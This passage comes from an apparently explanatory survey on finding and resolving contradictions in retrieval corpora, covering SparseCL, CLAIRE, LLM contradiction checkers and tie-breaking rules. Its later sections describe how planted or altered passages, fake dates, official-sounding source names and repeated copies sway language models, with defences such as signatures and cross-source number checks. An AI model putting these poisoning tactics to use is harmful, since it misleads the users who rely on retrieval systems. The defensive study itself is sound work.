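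The method could compute this score for every passage in the corpus, but Xu and colleagues first use an ordinary similarity index to fetch about 1,000 candidates with the highest cosine similarity, then re-rank only those. They regard this as almost equivalent to searching the whole corpus. It works only if the contradicting passage is among those candidates, which on NQ make up the top 0.04% of passages. That assumption seems safe for an obscure fact, but in a news archive with thousands of near-identical reports on one event, agreeing passages could fill the shortlist and crowd out a contradicting one.

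Without a shortlist to re-rank, a search by Hoyer sparsity has to go through the corpus passage by passage. Xu and colleagues know of no fast index for Hoyer sparsity like those for cosine similarity, and leave open whether one exists.

### What the retrieval tests found

The debate test uses Arguana, a collection of 6,753 pairs of arguments and counter-arguments from a debating website. The search starts from an argument and has to find its counter-argument. The other two tests use passages from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which GPT-4 paraphrased and also contradicted in three ways. The search starts from a paraphrase of a passage and has to find that passage's three contradictions in a corpus that also contains the paraphrases.

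Xu and colleagues compared SparseCL with untrained cosine similarity and with a simple rival. The rival put the words "Not true:" in front of the passage to check and trained the embedding model on the same contradictions, using cosine similarity. The scores are NDCG@10:

| Test set | Embedding model | Cosine, untrained | "Not true:", trained | Untrained cosine plus sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
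| Arguana | BGE | 0.658 | 0.644 | 0.704 |
| Arguana | UAE | 0.683 | 0.637 | 0.743 |
| Arguana | GTE | 0.725 | 0.711 | 0.797 |
| MS MARCO | BGE | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.909 |
| MS MARCO | UAE | 0.597 | 0.858 | 0.902 |
| MS MARCO | GTE | 0.603 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 0.595 | 0.804 | 0.967 |
| HotpotQA | UAE | 0.587 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| HotpotQA | GTE | 0.597 | 0.690 | 0.977 |

SparseCL scores highest in every row, but its lead depends on the method it is compared with. With GTE on HotpotQA, it raises the score from 0.597 to 0.977. With UAE, adding a two-word prefix and using ordinary training scores almost as well. The prefix may help because it gives a passage different embeddings when it is used as a search and when it is stored, which loosens the geometric constraint. However, the prefix method's results are inconsistent, and on Arguana it did worse than no training.

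The untrained scores of about 0.6 are also better than they look. If the two other paraphrases took ranks 1 and 2 and the three contradictions took ranks 3 to 5, NDCG@10 would be 0.62. Cosine search therefore probably found most of the contradictions and ranked them just below the paraphrases. An owner who can reliably check each candidate could use that list as it is. SparseCL would mainly reduce the number of candidates to check.

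This saving grows with the number of passages that agree. The researchers also had GPT-4 paraphrase the Arguana arguments, and they put one, two or three versions of each into the corpus. With BGE, the score of plain cosine search fell from 0.561 with one version to 0.355 with two and 0.267 with three. With sparsity, the score barely changed (0.682, 0.679 and 0.675). So the correct passages that help protect an answer also make a false passage harder to find by similarity alone.

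### How far the results carry over

The highest scores come from contradictions written by GPT-4, which tend to change nearly every detail, as in the ice hockey example. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 relied too heavily on swapping words for their opposites.

Some of the published examples are hardly contradictions. In one, GPT-4 turned a definition of a monosubstituted alkene, a type of molecule, into a definition of a disubstituted alkene. Both definitions can be true, and a cleaner that treated them as a conflict could delete a valid passage. The researchers had two people check 500 items, and their labels agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the same standard but not how strict it was.

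Sparsity separates contradicting from implying pairs of ordinary sentences much less clearly. After training on SNLI, the average sparsity score was 0.376 for contradicting pairs and 0.347 for implying pairs. On MNLI, a similar collection with more varied text, the averages were 0.422 and 0.364. The gap between GPT-4's contradictions and paraphrases on HotpotQA was several times wider. None of these tests isolates the effect of changing a single fact in a long passage.

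Choosing α is another difficulty. The researchers set it separately for each model and data set, using validation examples with known contradictions, and the values in their 2024 version range from 0.12 to 5.44. With one trained GTE model, the best value was 0.20 on Arguana and 5.44 on HotpotQA. A corpus owner would have to compile a list of known contradictions to tune α.

However, using the wrong α does not always lower the score much. Xu and colleagues trained BGE on MS MARCO and tested it on HotpotQA with the α tuned for MS MARCO. It scored 0.881, compared with 0.886 after re-tuning α and 0.967 for a model trained on HotpotQA itself. When they trained on HotpotQA and tested on MS MARCO, keeping the old α lowered the score more, from 0.877 to 0.822. GPT-4 wrote both sets from the same instructions, so these results show that the method works on new subjects, but not whether it works on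 new kinds of contradiction.

The researchers also used SparseCL to remove contradictions from a corpus, but this required a trusted passage for each group of conflicting ones.

### Later embedding methods

Sparacino and colleagues kept cosine similarity but added an instruction to the search stating the desired relation, such as to find statements that reject a claim. The instruction had little effect on existing models' results. The researchers then trained Qwen3 on triples in which the wrong answer was always an argument about the same claim from the opposite side. On arguments from the same collection that were not used in training, the share of results on the wrong side fell from 39.7% to 2%.

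But the model had also become worse at staying on topic. On a set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results that took the requested stance but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. The researchers reduced this problem, which they call topical collapse, by training on a mix of wrong answers, some on the wrong side, some about the wrong claim and some both. They also replaced half of the wrong-side arguments with close rewrites that kept the facts but removed their connection to the claim. On another test set, the off-topic share fell from 11.7% to 7.8%.

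The two smaller models tested could not learn both to stay on topic and to retrieve passages from the correct side. For BGE-Large, the same changes reduced off-topic results but nearly doubled the share of results on the wrong side, to 23.2%. SparseCL may be less prone to this problem because it uses a separate cosine term to match the subject, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

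Other work leaves the embedding model as it is. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) starts from the idea that embeddings already contain information about negation, but that other information outweighs it. The method learns a weight for each number in the embedding, so that a text's embedding becomes more similar to that of its paraphrase than to that of its negation. A setting controls how much general meaning the embeddings lose in exchange. The owner can apply the weights to stored embeddings without recomputing the embeddings, which helps when there are millions of passages.

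*E-SENS* (2026) addresses the related problem of searches that exclude something. It splits the search into parts and lowers the score of documents that match the excluded part, again without changing any embeddings. The method would need adapting to find contradictions, because a passage being checked contains no statement of what to exclude.

### Shortlists from keywords and shared names

Keyword search and pattern matching can produce a shortlist without embeddings. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, looked for research abstracts that contradict a sentence from a medical answer. Their pipeline fetches 1,000 documents with BM25, keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns common in clinical writing, and passes those to a model that judges whether each one contradicts the claim. The pipeline returns the first three that do.

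They developed the system on SciFact and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result. On contradictions, the keyword pipeline scored 0.750 and their more complex embedding strategies scored 0.023. The pipeline also placed second among the teams in an official evaluation of contradiction finding. Adding a filter to embedding search also improved its results on contradictions, though it then found less supporting evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that embeddings are worse in general.

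The negation filter suits medical abstracts, where a conflicting result often contains a phrase like "no evidence of". It would discard the Newton passage, which credits the carol to a different writer without using a negation. It would also discard passages that contradict others only on a date, number or place, so the owner of a general corpus would do better to drop the filter and send more candidates to the judging model.

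Comparing only passages that mention the same thing also saves work. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) pairs documents that share either a named entity, such as a person or organisation, or a label for the piece of knowledge they discuss. A language model then classifies each pair. Splitting the NQ passages into equal groups of 100 would leave about 133 million pairs to check, roughly one for every 27,000 pairs in the full set. But real groups are uneven. A name that occurs in 100,000 passages would produce five billion pairs by itself, so common names need a further filter. A misspelt name or a missing label can also leave two conflicting documents unpaired.

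*BioDivergence* (2026) looks for conflicting claims in biomedical abstracts by scoring pairs. The score weights semantic similarity at 0.35, signs of disagreement at 0.35, shared entities at 0.15 and matching types of claim at 0.10, then subtracts a penalty based on publication years. It keeps up to 10,000 pairs in each field, all with a similarity of at least 0.40 and a total score of at least 0.25. The cap makes the workload predictable, but in a large field it can exclude real conflicts because 10,000 other pairs scored higher.

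A fixed similarity threshold can have the same effect. *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a study of health questions, found that the largest group of documents (5,492) had high contradiction scores (0.8 to 1.0) but only moderate similarity scores (0.2 to 0.4). Its explanation is that documents of intermediate relevance are the most likely to conflict. That similarity range was also the most common among documents with little contradiction, however, so the pattern may partly reflect how common those scores are overall. The study's similarity score also accounts for the diversity of the results, so a threshold of 0.40 is not directly comparable. Still, a strict cut-off could remove many conflicts before a model judges them.

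An owner can measure this loss by adding known contradictions to a copy of the corpus, including subtle ones such as a single changed date, and counting how many reach the shortlist. Later checks can't recover the ones that don't. If too many are missing, the owner can lengthen the shortlist or merge candidates from keyword and embedding search, though either change adds more pairs to confirm.

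## Confirming that two passages really conflict

SparseCL or a keyword search produces a shortlist of possible contradictions, but many of the passages on it will agree with the one under review or discuss something else. Before removing anything, the owner needs a slower check that compares what the passages state. Most systems split a passage into single statements, look up evidence on each one, have a model judge whether the evidence contradicts it, and turn that judgment into a score.

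### From a passage to a score

Two passages can agree on nearly everything and conflict on one date, so checkers usually work with atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense alone. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, which describes Lúcio Costa as 29 when a minister chose him to design a new ministry building in 1936. One atomic fact in that sentence is that Costa was 29 in 1936. A search for Costa finds another article that gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. To detect the conflict, the judging model has to calculate his age from the birth date.

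Splitting passages into individual facts often introduces errors. Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 short blocks of Wikipedia text into 89,300 facts, and a quick filter picked out 1,880 that other Wikipedia text seemed to contradict. People then checked these facts against their source text and kept only 955. A badly extracted fact is probably more likely to look contradictory than a good one, so it helps to compare a suspicious fact with its own passage first.

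In natural language inference (NLI), a model judges whether evidence supports a fact, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to tell. An owner can use a small model trained for this task or a general language model, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) includes both among the methods it compares. One method uses DeBERTa, a small model that reads two texts together, to find contradictory pairs among the retrieved passages, and then answers from a consistent subset. Another asks GPT-4o-mini to find the conflicts, classify them and write a resolution in a single call.

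*LegalWiz* (2025), which covers contradictions in legal documents, combines the two approaches. It runs a fast filter and an entailment check, then asks GPT-4o whether both statements can be true at the same time. This question is useful because two statements can conflict even if neither contains a word like "not".

The result is usually a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags every fact that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real conflicts but also flags more valid facts. Semnani and colleagues used half of their labelled facts to choose thresholds of 0.5 for one system and 0.6 for another, then tested them on the other half. For a system that judges each piece of evidence separately, they counted the contradicting passages instead and found that the best threshold was one passage.

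### Conflicts within one document, between two, and among three

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, sort contradictions by how many documents it takes to see them.

A self-contradiction occurs within a single document. In one example, a basketball player's biography ranks the player among a league's top five all-time scorers as of 26 February 2017, and the next sentence denies it. Real cases are less obvious. Wikipedia's article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave the building 67 storeys in its introduction and 70 in its fact box. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer traced the 70 to apparent vandalism in 2020 (*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, 2025). The figure had stood for about five years in one of the encyclopedia's most carefully reviewed articles.

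A pair contradiction occurs between two documents. For example, the Detroit Shock won the 2003 WNBA basketball championship according to one document, but lost the final to the Los Angeles Sparks according to another.

In a conditional contradiction, two documents conflict only in light of a third. Suppose one document reports that the Smith family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, and another that the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter. Both can be true. If a third document adds that the family takes only one vacation a year, always in winter, the first two seem incompatible. But that assumes the Smiths need a vacation to ski, which none of the documents states, and they might live next to a ski slope. Such unstated assumptions make these cases hard to label.

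Semnani and colleagues found a firmer example in Wikipedia. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article located that sentence on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated the inscription to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. The second and third articles contradict the first only when read together.

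Checking for conditional contradictions takes far more comparisons than checking pairs, because 20 retrieved documents form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. Standard NLI models also accept only two texts at a time. Gokul and colleagues therefore gave a language model the whole set of documents and asked once whether it contained conflicting information.

The test set contained 1,867 cases built from HotpotQA documents, with contradictions written by Claude 3 Sonnet. Of these, 491 contained a self-contradiction, 356 a pair contradiction, 320 a conditional contradiction, and 700 no contradiction. The models tested were Claude 3 Sonnet, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model was tested with a plain prompt and with a prompt to think step by step.

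Claude 3 Sonnet, using step-by-step reasoning, gave the best result. It found about 660 of the 1,167 contradictory cases (a recall of 0.566) and wrongly flagged about 34 of the 700 clean ones, so 95.1% of the cases it flagged really contained a contradiction (a precision of 0.951).

Precision would be much lower in a cleaner corpus. In this test, 63% of the cases were contradictory. If only 1% were, then 10,000 cases would include 100 contradictory ones, of which the model would find about 57. At the same false positive rate of 4.9%, it would also flag about 480 of the 9,900 clean cases. Precision would fall to about 11% simply because contradictions were rarer.

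Pair contradictions were the easiest to detect. The larger Llama model found 89% of them with a plain prompt, and Sonnet found 83% when thinking step by step. Self-contradictions were generally the hardest, and no model found more than 46% of them. Splitting a document into atomic facts might help, since it turns a self-contradiction into a comparison of two short statements, but the study did not test this.

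The prompt affected recall as much as the model did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Sonnet's recall from 0.296 to 0.566 but cut the larger Llama model's from 0.535 to 0.198. Most models also did better when the contradiction concerned an important statement in the document, so minor errors, such as a wrong date in a subordinate clause, may be harder to detect.

Some of the contradictions the models missed may not have been real. Gokul and colleagues showed 140 contradictory cases to two annotators, who marked 84 of the 100 self and pair contradictions as conflicting but only 17 of the 40 conditional ones. The researchers re-read the 16 rejected self and pair cases, judged them contradictory, and took the rejections as a sign of how subtle the contradictions were. But in one published conditional example, the two documents that should exclude each other are identical. The models'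 recall on conditional contradictions is therefore probably higher than reported.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, looked for conflicts that nobody had created for a test. For an atomic fact f from a corpus C, they define the task as

CLID(C, f) = True if some set of documents E in C gives NLI(E, f) = Refutes, and False otherwise

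where CLID stands for corpus-level inconsistency detection. Ordinary fact-checking assumes that the corpus agrees with itself, so it can stop at the first good piece of evidence. For example, one Wikipedia article had a French nobleman, born in 1492, receiving the title of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table in another article dated the title's creation 23 years earlier. A fact-checker who found support for 1515 would stop there and never see the table. Showing that a fact has no conflict would take a search of the whole corpus, so in practice "consistent" means that a reasonable search found nothing.

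The CLAIRE system has a language model search Wikipedia, read the results and decide what to look up next. In the main tests, it could take up to ten steps and fetched 15 passages per search. To avoid misunderstandings, one tool gathers information on people or things with similar names and summarises how they differ, and another explains unfamiliar terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. CLAIRE then gives the fact being checked an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 and shows its evidence to a person, who makes the decision.

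The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 atomic facts drawn at random from the 1 November 2024 version of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across all of English Wikipedia, that interval would be 38 million to 122 million facts.

The 3.3% is a minimum, because CLAIRE can miss conflicts. It is not an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct side of the conflict, and a false statement that nothing else contradicts is not counted. The other 21 flags were false alarms, so if an owner had deleted everything CLAIRE flagged, only about half of the deletions would have involved a real conflict.

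Conflicts also affect data sets used to test question-answering systems. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. A system that rejected one of these claims because of that content would be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

To test automatic checkers, the team compiled WikiCollide, the 955 facts left after the check for extraction errors. People judged 331 of them, or 34.7%, to be in conflict with the rest of Wikipedia. As Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, points out, the selection deliberately favours likely conflicts, so that percentage does not describe Wikipedia as a whole. The types of conflict are more informative:

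| Type of conflict | Share of the 331 |
|---|---|
| Numbers that clearly differ | 31.7% |
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Direct negation, or a different answer where only one is possible | 14.8% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Different people, organisations or places | 6.0% |
| Contradictions that need inference | 2.7% |
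| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Geography | 1.2% |

More than half of the real conflicts are about numbers, and many of those that differ by one unit involve years or other historical dates. So real conflicts are often much smaller than those in the GPT-4 rewrites used to train and test SparseCL.

### How well automatic checkers do

The main score on WikiCollide is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real conflicts flagged against the share of consistent facts wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting fact scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

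Suppose three conflicting facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two consistent ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a conflicting fact with a consistent one. The conflicting fact scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

With GPT-4o, CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1% on the test half of WikiCollide, which means it ranked a consistent and an inconsistent fact in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A simpler system, which retrieved evidence and had GPT-4o judge all of it in one call, reached 73.0%, so CLAIRE's extra searching and clarifying added about two points. Judging each passage separately gave 72.2%. At its chosen threshold, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent.

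These cases are hard because a weaker checker had already flagged a possible conflict in every fact, so the sample excludes the facts that are easy to recognize as consistent. The AUROC would probably be higher on an ordinary sample, although the random sample of 700 also produced nearly as many false alarms as real conflicts.

CLAIRE is more convincing as an assistant. Semnani and colleagues asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to look for inconsistencies for 30 minutes with CLAIRE and 30 minutes with any other tools they liked. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The sample is small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, but the result fits the idea that people are better at judging a conflict than at finding the page that conflicts.

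### Why checkers flag valid passages

The most frequent mistake Semnani and colleagues describe is confusing people or things that share a name. One Wikipedia fact gave 1859 as the birth year of a Jonathan Browning, while another article covers the gunsmith Jonathan Browning, born in 1805. Both are linked to the same firearms company, and the dates look like a contradiction, but the man born in 1859 was the gunsmith's son. Comparing atomic facts makes this mistake more likely, because an atomic fact keeps the name but drops the sentence that identifies the person.

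Rounding and notation also cause false alarms. One article put the 5-cent New York subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money, and another put it at $1.70. The annotators did not count this as a conflict, because the writer of the first article may have rounded. Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄ are both accepted formulas for the mineral chrysoberyl, and an album can have both a Japanese title and an English one. The owner needs a rule for such cases before labelling any examples. Otherwise, reviewers may disagree about whether population figures of 4.8 million and 5 million conflict.

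Statements that disagree can both be correct if they describe different times. For example, a corpus that mixes the 2016 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia has two different presidents of Peru. CLAIRE sometimes flagged such pairs when the atomic fact had lost its date. The obvious precaution is to store each fact with the date of its document and the date it refers to, but many pages don't make clear what date their figures describe.

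A checker can also mistake differing beliefs for a contradiction. "Alice believes Earth is flat" does not contradict "Bob believes Earth is round", since both can be true. If the checker drops "Alice believes", it attributes to the passage a claim that the passage never made. CLAIRE also confused what someone intended with what that person did.

Historians and scientists also disagree, and a consensus can change. A corpus that properly covers a disputed event should contain conflicting accounts, and removing one would make it less accurate. A better NLI model would not solve this problem, because the accounts really do conflict.

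*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that read undergraduate physics texts and reported 19 contradictions, all of which reviewers confirmed as genuine. One was between p = mv, the momentum of an ordinary object, and p = h/λ, the momentum of a photon. Each formula is correct for its own kind of object, and in every other pair, too, each statement was correct where it applied. Whether such pairs count as contradictions depends on the definition used. The remedy was to add a note on when each statement applies. Deleting one side of any pair would have removed correct information from the corpus.

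A checker can label the kind of disagreement between two passages instead of only answering yes or no. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) separates direct conflicts from differences in level of detail, changes over time and gaps in the data. A corpus owner could use similar labels and consider removal only for direct conflicts, though the checker may get the label wrong too.

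### What newer models have changed

The tests by Gokul and Semnani used models from 2024 and early 2025. ContraDoc allows a cleaner comparison over time. It has 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 documents with none. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the older GPT-4o on it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and a Perplexity model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text.

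| Checker | Contradictory documents missed | Consistent documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its first answer | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31% | 13% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 45% | 5% |

GPT-6 Sol raises far fewer false alarms than GPT-4o does with a plain prompt, but it misses somewhat more contradictions. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its answer produced almost the same result. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompts differed and Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation. Still, GPT-6 Sol missed nearly a third of the contradictions in documents of about 38 sentences, which is poor for a model of its generation.

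Perplexity's model found 91% of contradictions made by inserting a sentence but only 32% of those made by replacing one, probably because a replacement leaves less in the document that directly opposes the false sentence.

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol check whether answers stuck to the source documents supplied with them, it missed 6% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 29% of the faithful ones. Perplexity's model missed 31% and wrongly flagged 3%. The average of the two error rates was about the same for both models. Perplexity's model is safer if the corpus owner plans to delete flagged passages automatically, because it raises fewer false alarms, but a team that reviews every flag might prefer GPT-6 Sol because it misses less.

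Price could still decide which model to use. In the tests for internal contradictions, 1,646 checks cost $4.48 with GPT-6 Sol and under 3 cents with Perplexity's model. At those rates, checking 20 candidates for each of the 2.68 million passages in the NQ collection would cost about $146,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $880 with Perplexity's model. The exact costs depend on text length, but the cheaper model makes a full pass over a large corpus affordable.

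Raising the confidence threshold is a less reliable way to reduce false alarms than it seems. GPT-6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 88% of its decisions, which included 69% of its errors, so acting only on those decisions would keep most of the mistakes. The specialised decision models were less overconfident on average, but their confidence was also only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. It's safer to label a few hundred pairs from the corpus by hand and use them to choose the threshold than to assume that a reported confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

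In long real documents, most reported contradictions are still false. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) had two language models look for contradictions in ten privacy policies. Only 18 of their 120 reports were correct, and the best combination of model and prompt reached a precision of 26.3%. Two older tools built for privacy policies found no true contradictions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models good enough to extract evidence from research papers did poorly at identifying contradictions within them.

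Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, improved precision by requiring more evidence for each reported conflict. They searched OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, for conflicting rules. The document's 405 rules make over 80,000 pairs, so they sorted the rules by topic and authority into 32 groups and had a language model check each group. The model could report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explained why no response could satisfy both, and showed that the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict.

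The method reported 13 conflicts, and people confirmed only five. In one of these, a user wants comments added to code that contains a syntax error. One rule tells the model to leave the rest of the text alone, and another requires the code to run. The method's precision of 38.5% was still the best of the six methods compared. Examples and exceptions elsewhere in a document often resolve an apparent conflict, so a checker that sees only the two statements will report conflicts that a reader of the whole document would not.

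Bayer's experiment with GPT-5 is more encouraging. Every day for a month, starting on 5 October 2025, Bayer asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in that day's featured article, a status held by about 0.1% of Wikipedia articles. It found at least one error that Bayer accepted as valid in 28 of the 31 articles. ChatGPT could search the web, so it was not limited to finding contradictions within Wikipedia.

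It also made false reports, partly because the prompt assumed that an error existed. For instance, it rejected a source for a video game's sales because the source was mainly about another game, even though it contained the figure. In other cases, it reported text as missing when only its own copy of the page lacked it. An owner can avoid this mistake by checking that tables and fact boxes survived the conversion to plain text.

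Current models also often overlook conflicts they aren't asked about directly. For *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicting numbers in document collections for 11 legal review tasks. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 write reports on anything worrying in the files. Working alone, a model came across both numbers in 50.2% of the conflicts but flagged only 16.2%.

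When the documents were divided among several copies of the model, the copies together read both numbers in more of the conflicts (68.7%), but the final reports flagged only 13.2%. The copies often left one of the numbers out of their summaries, so the model writing the report never received both. The final reports flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when a single copy had read both numbers, but only 10.0% when different copies had read them. A cleaning system should therefore give the same model both passages in their original wording and ask whether they conflict.

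## Deciding which side to remove, with a full cleaning run

A confirmed conflict shows that two passages can't both be right. It doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes both are.

One real case involves the US standard deduction, an amount of income that people can subtract before tax without listing their expenses. The tax agency (the IRS) originally set the 2025 deduction at $15,000 for single filers, according to Axios' *IRS releases new tax brackets, increases tax deductions* (2025). A law of 4 July 2025 raised it to $15,750, the figure in the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. A collection of tax advice from that summer would have had many pages with $15,000 and perhaps only one with the correct figure of $15,750.

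Suppose instead that an employee had secretly changed one page to $15,500 before the law passed. Again one page contradicts many, but this time the one page is wrong. A model that compares the passages would report the same kind of conflict in both cases. The usual rules for breaking the tie would treat them like this:

| Rule | Correct update to $15,750 | False change to $15,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a reference passage | Kept only if the reference is up to date | Removed |
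| Trust signed documents | Undecided, since old and new pages are both signed | Undecided, since the employee can sign too |
| Trust the newest page | Kept | Kept |
| Trust the figure with the most sources | Removed | Removed |
| Trust what the language model already knows | Kept only if the model has learned of the new law | Removed if the model knows the figure |

Going by date accepts both changes and going by majority rejects both, so neither rule can tell an update from sabotage.

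### Trusted passages and named sources

A trusted reference passage is a text that the owner takes as true, such as a statute or the current version of a company policy. The cleaner searches for passages that contradict it and removes them. This decides which side to remove in every conflict, but only for facts that the references cover, and somebody has to keep the references current. The IRS's original announcement was highly authoritative, but it was wrong by the following July, and an owner who still relied on it would have deleted the correct page.

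Ranking sources takes less work than choosing individual passages. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that language models already favour some kinds of sources over others. They tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributed each fact to a fictional source, and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, and 11 of the 13 favoured both over private individuals and social media accounts.

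The agencies in this test did not exist, so their names alone swayed the models. Anyone who plants a passage can put an official-sounding name on it. A ranking also can't settle the tax example, because both figures come from the same agency.

Digital signatures deal with the false names. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a document in exactly its present form. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government question-answering systems that refuses any document without a valid signature, which keeps out strangers posing as an agency. But an employee with a signing key can alter a figure and sign the result, and the system will accept it. An owner who discovers one altered document can then use the signature records to find everything else that the same key signed.

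### Newer is not always right

Choosing the newest passage would settle the tax example correctly, but ordinary retrieval doesn't do this by itself. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60 days, where both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy. The same paper cites VersionRAG, which records how documents change between versions. VersionRAG reached 90% accuracy on questions about versioned documents, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

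Adding dates to the passages is not enough either. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers, models that reorder retrieved passages to put the most useful first. The questions were about current facts, such as who coaches a football club. Each came with one correct passage from an up-to-date Wikipedia page and 50 wrong ones, some outdated and others current but uninformative. Every passage carried its date. Of the wrong passages that a re-ranker placed above the correct one, 85% to 98% were outdated. Those shares would be high anyway if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, so they are weak evidence of a preference for old text. They do show that the re-rankers often failed to use the dates they were given.

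A system can explicitly favour recent passages, but it then does worse on facts that don't change. An and colleagues tried one such method, TempRALM. It raised mean average precision, a ranking score that runs here from 0 to 100, from 62.4 to 77.8 on changing facts, but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on unchanging ones. The authorship of "What Child Is This?" doesn't change, so a rule that prefers new pages would give a newly planted passage naming John Newton an advantage over an old, accurate one naming Dix.

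Dates are also easy to fake, because whoever controls a web page usually controls the date on it. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and changed nothing else. One Llama model then reversed more than a quarter of its choices between pairs of passages. This is compatible with the apparently opposite FRESCO result, because the old passages there also had different text, which often matched the question better. When the text is the same, a newer date can determine which passage a model chooses.

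The owner needs to know when a statement stopped being true. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 50 rules and recommendations whose old versions have end dates in official sources. They gave each model the same old document twice, once with a question date before the end date and once with a question date after it. A model that used the dates well would have followed the document in the first case and rejected it in the second.

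The dates alone made little difference. But when the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. For the tax corpus, this suggests adding a note to the old pages that the $15,000 figure ended with the law of 4 July, though someone still has to know about the law to write the note.

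Ahmed and colleagues also tried a re-ranker that combined relevance with recency. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates the gain was small, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

### Counting sources

If errors are scattered and the truth is widely repeated, the version with the most sources is probably correct. This reasoning fails when the fact itself has changed and the old version has had years to spread. It also fails if the sources copied one another, or if an attacker planted several passages that agree.

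Language models are poor at telling real agreement from repetition. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting information from a government source and from social media, the type of source the models trusted least. When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it, even though both copies named the same account. The repetition moved the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average. Two different accounts moved it by 34 points when each had its own copy of the text, but by only 6 when a single copy named both accounts. The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

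Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Schuster and colleagues did not let the models reason step by step, so current models may do better when they can. Still, removing copies and counting the sources with an ordinary program is safer than asking a model which version seems better supported.

### RAGShield's check across sources

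Patil's RAGShield contains such a program for numbers. Unlike defences that hold a vote among the passages retrieved for one question, it compares figures across the whole corpus, because changing a number barely affects an embedding. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the cosine similarity between the old and new passages was 0.9998. Of 174 passages with altered numbers, an embedding check caught none at the two looser thresholds tested and at most three at the strictest. More than half of the confirmed conflicts in Wikipedia's WikiCollide set are about numbers, so this weakness matters outside tax law too.

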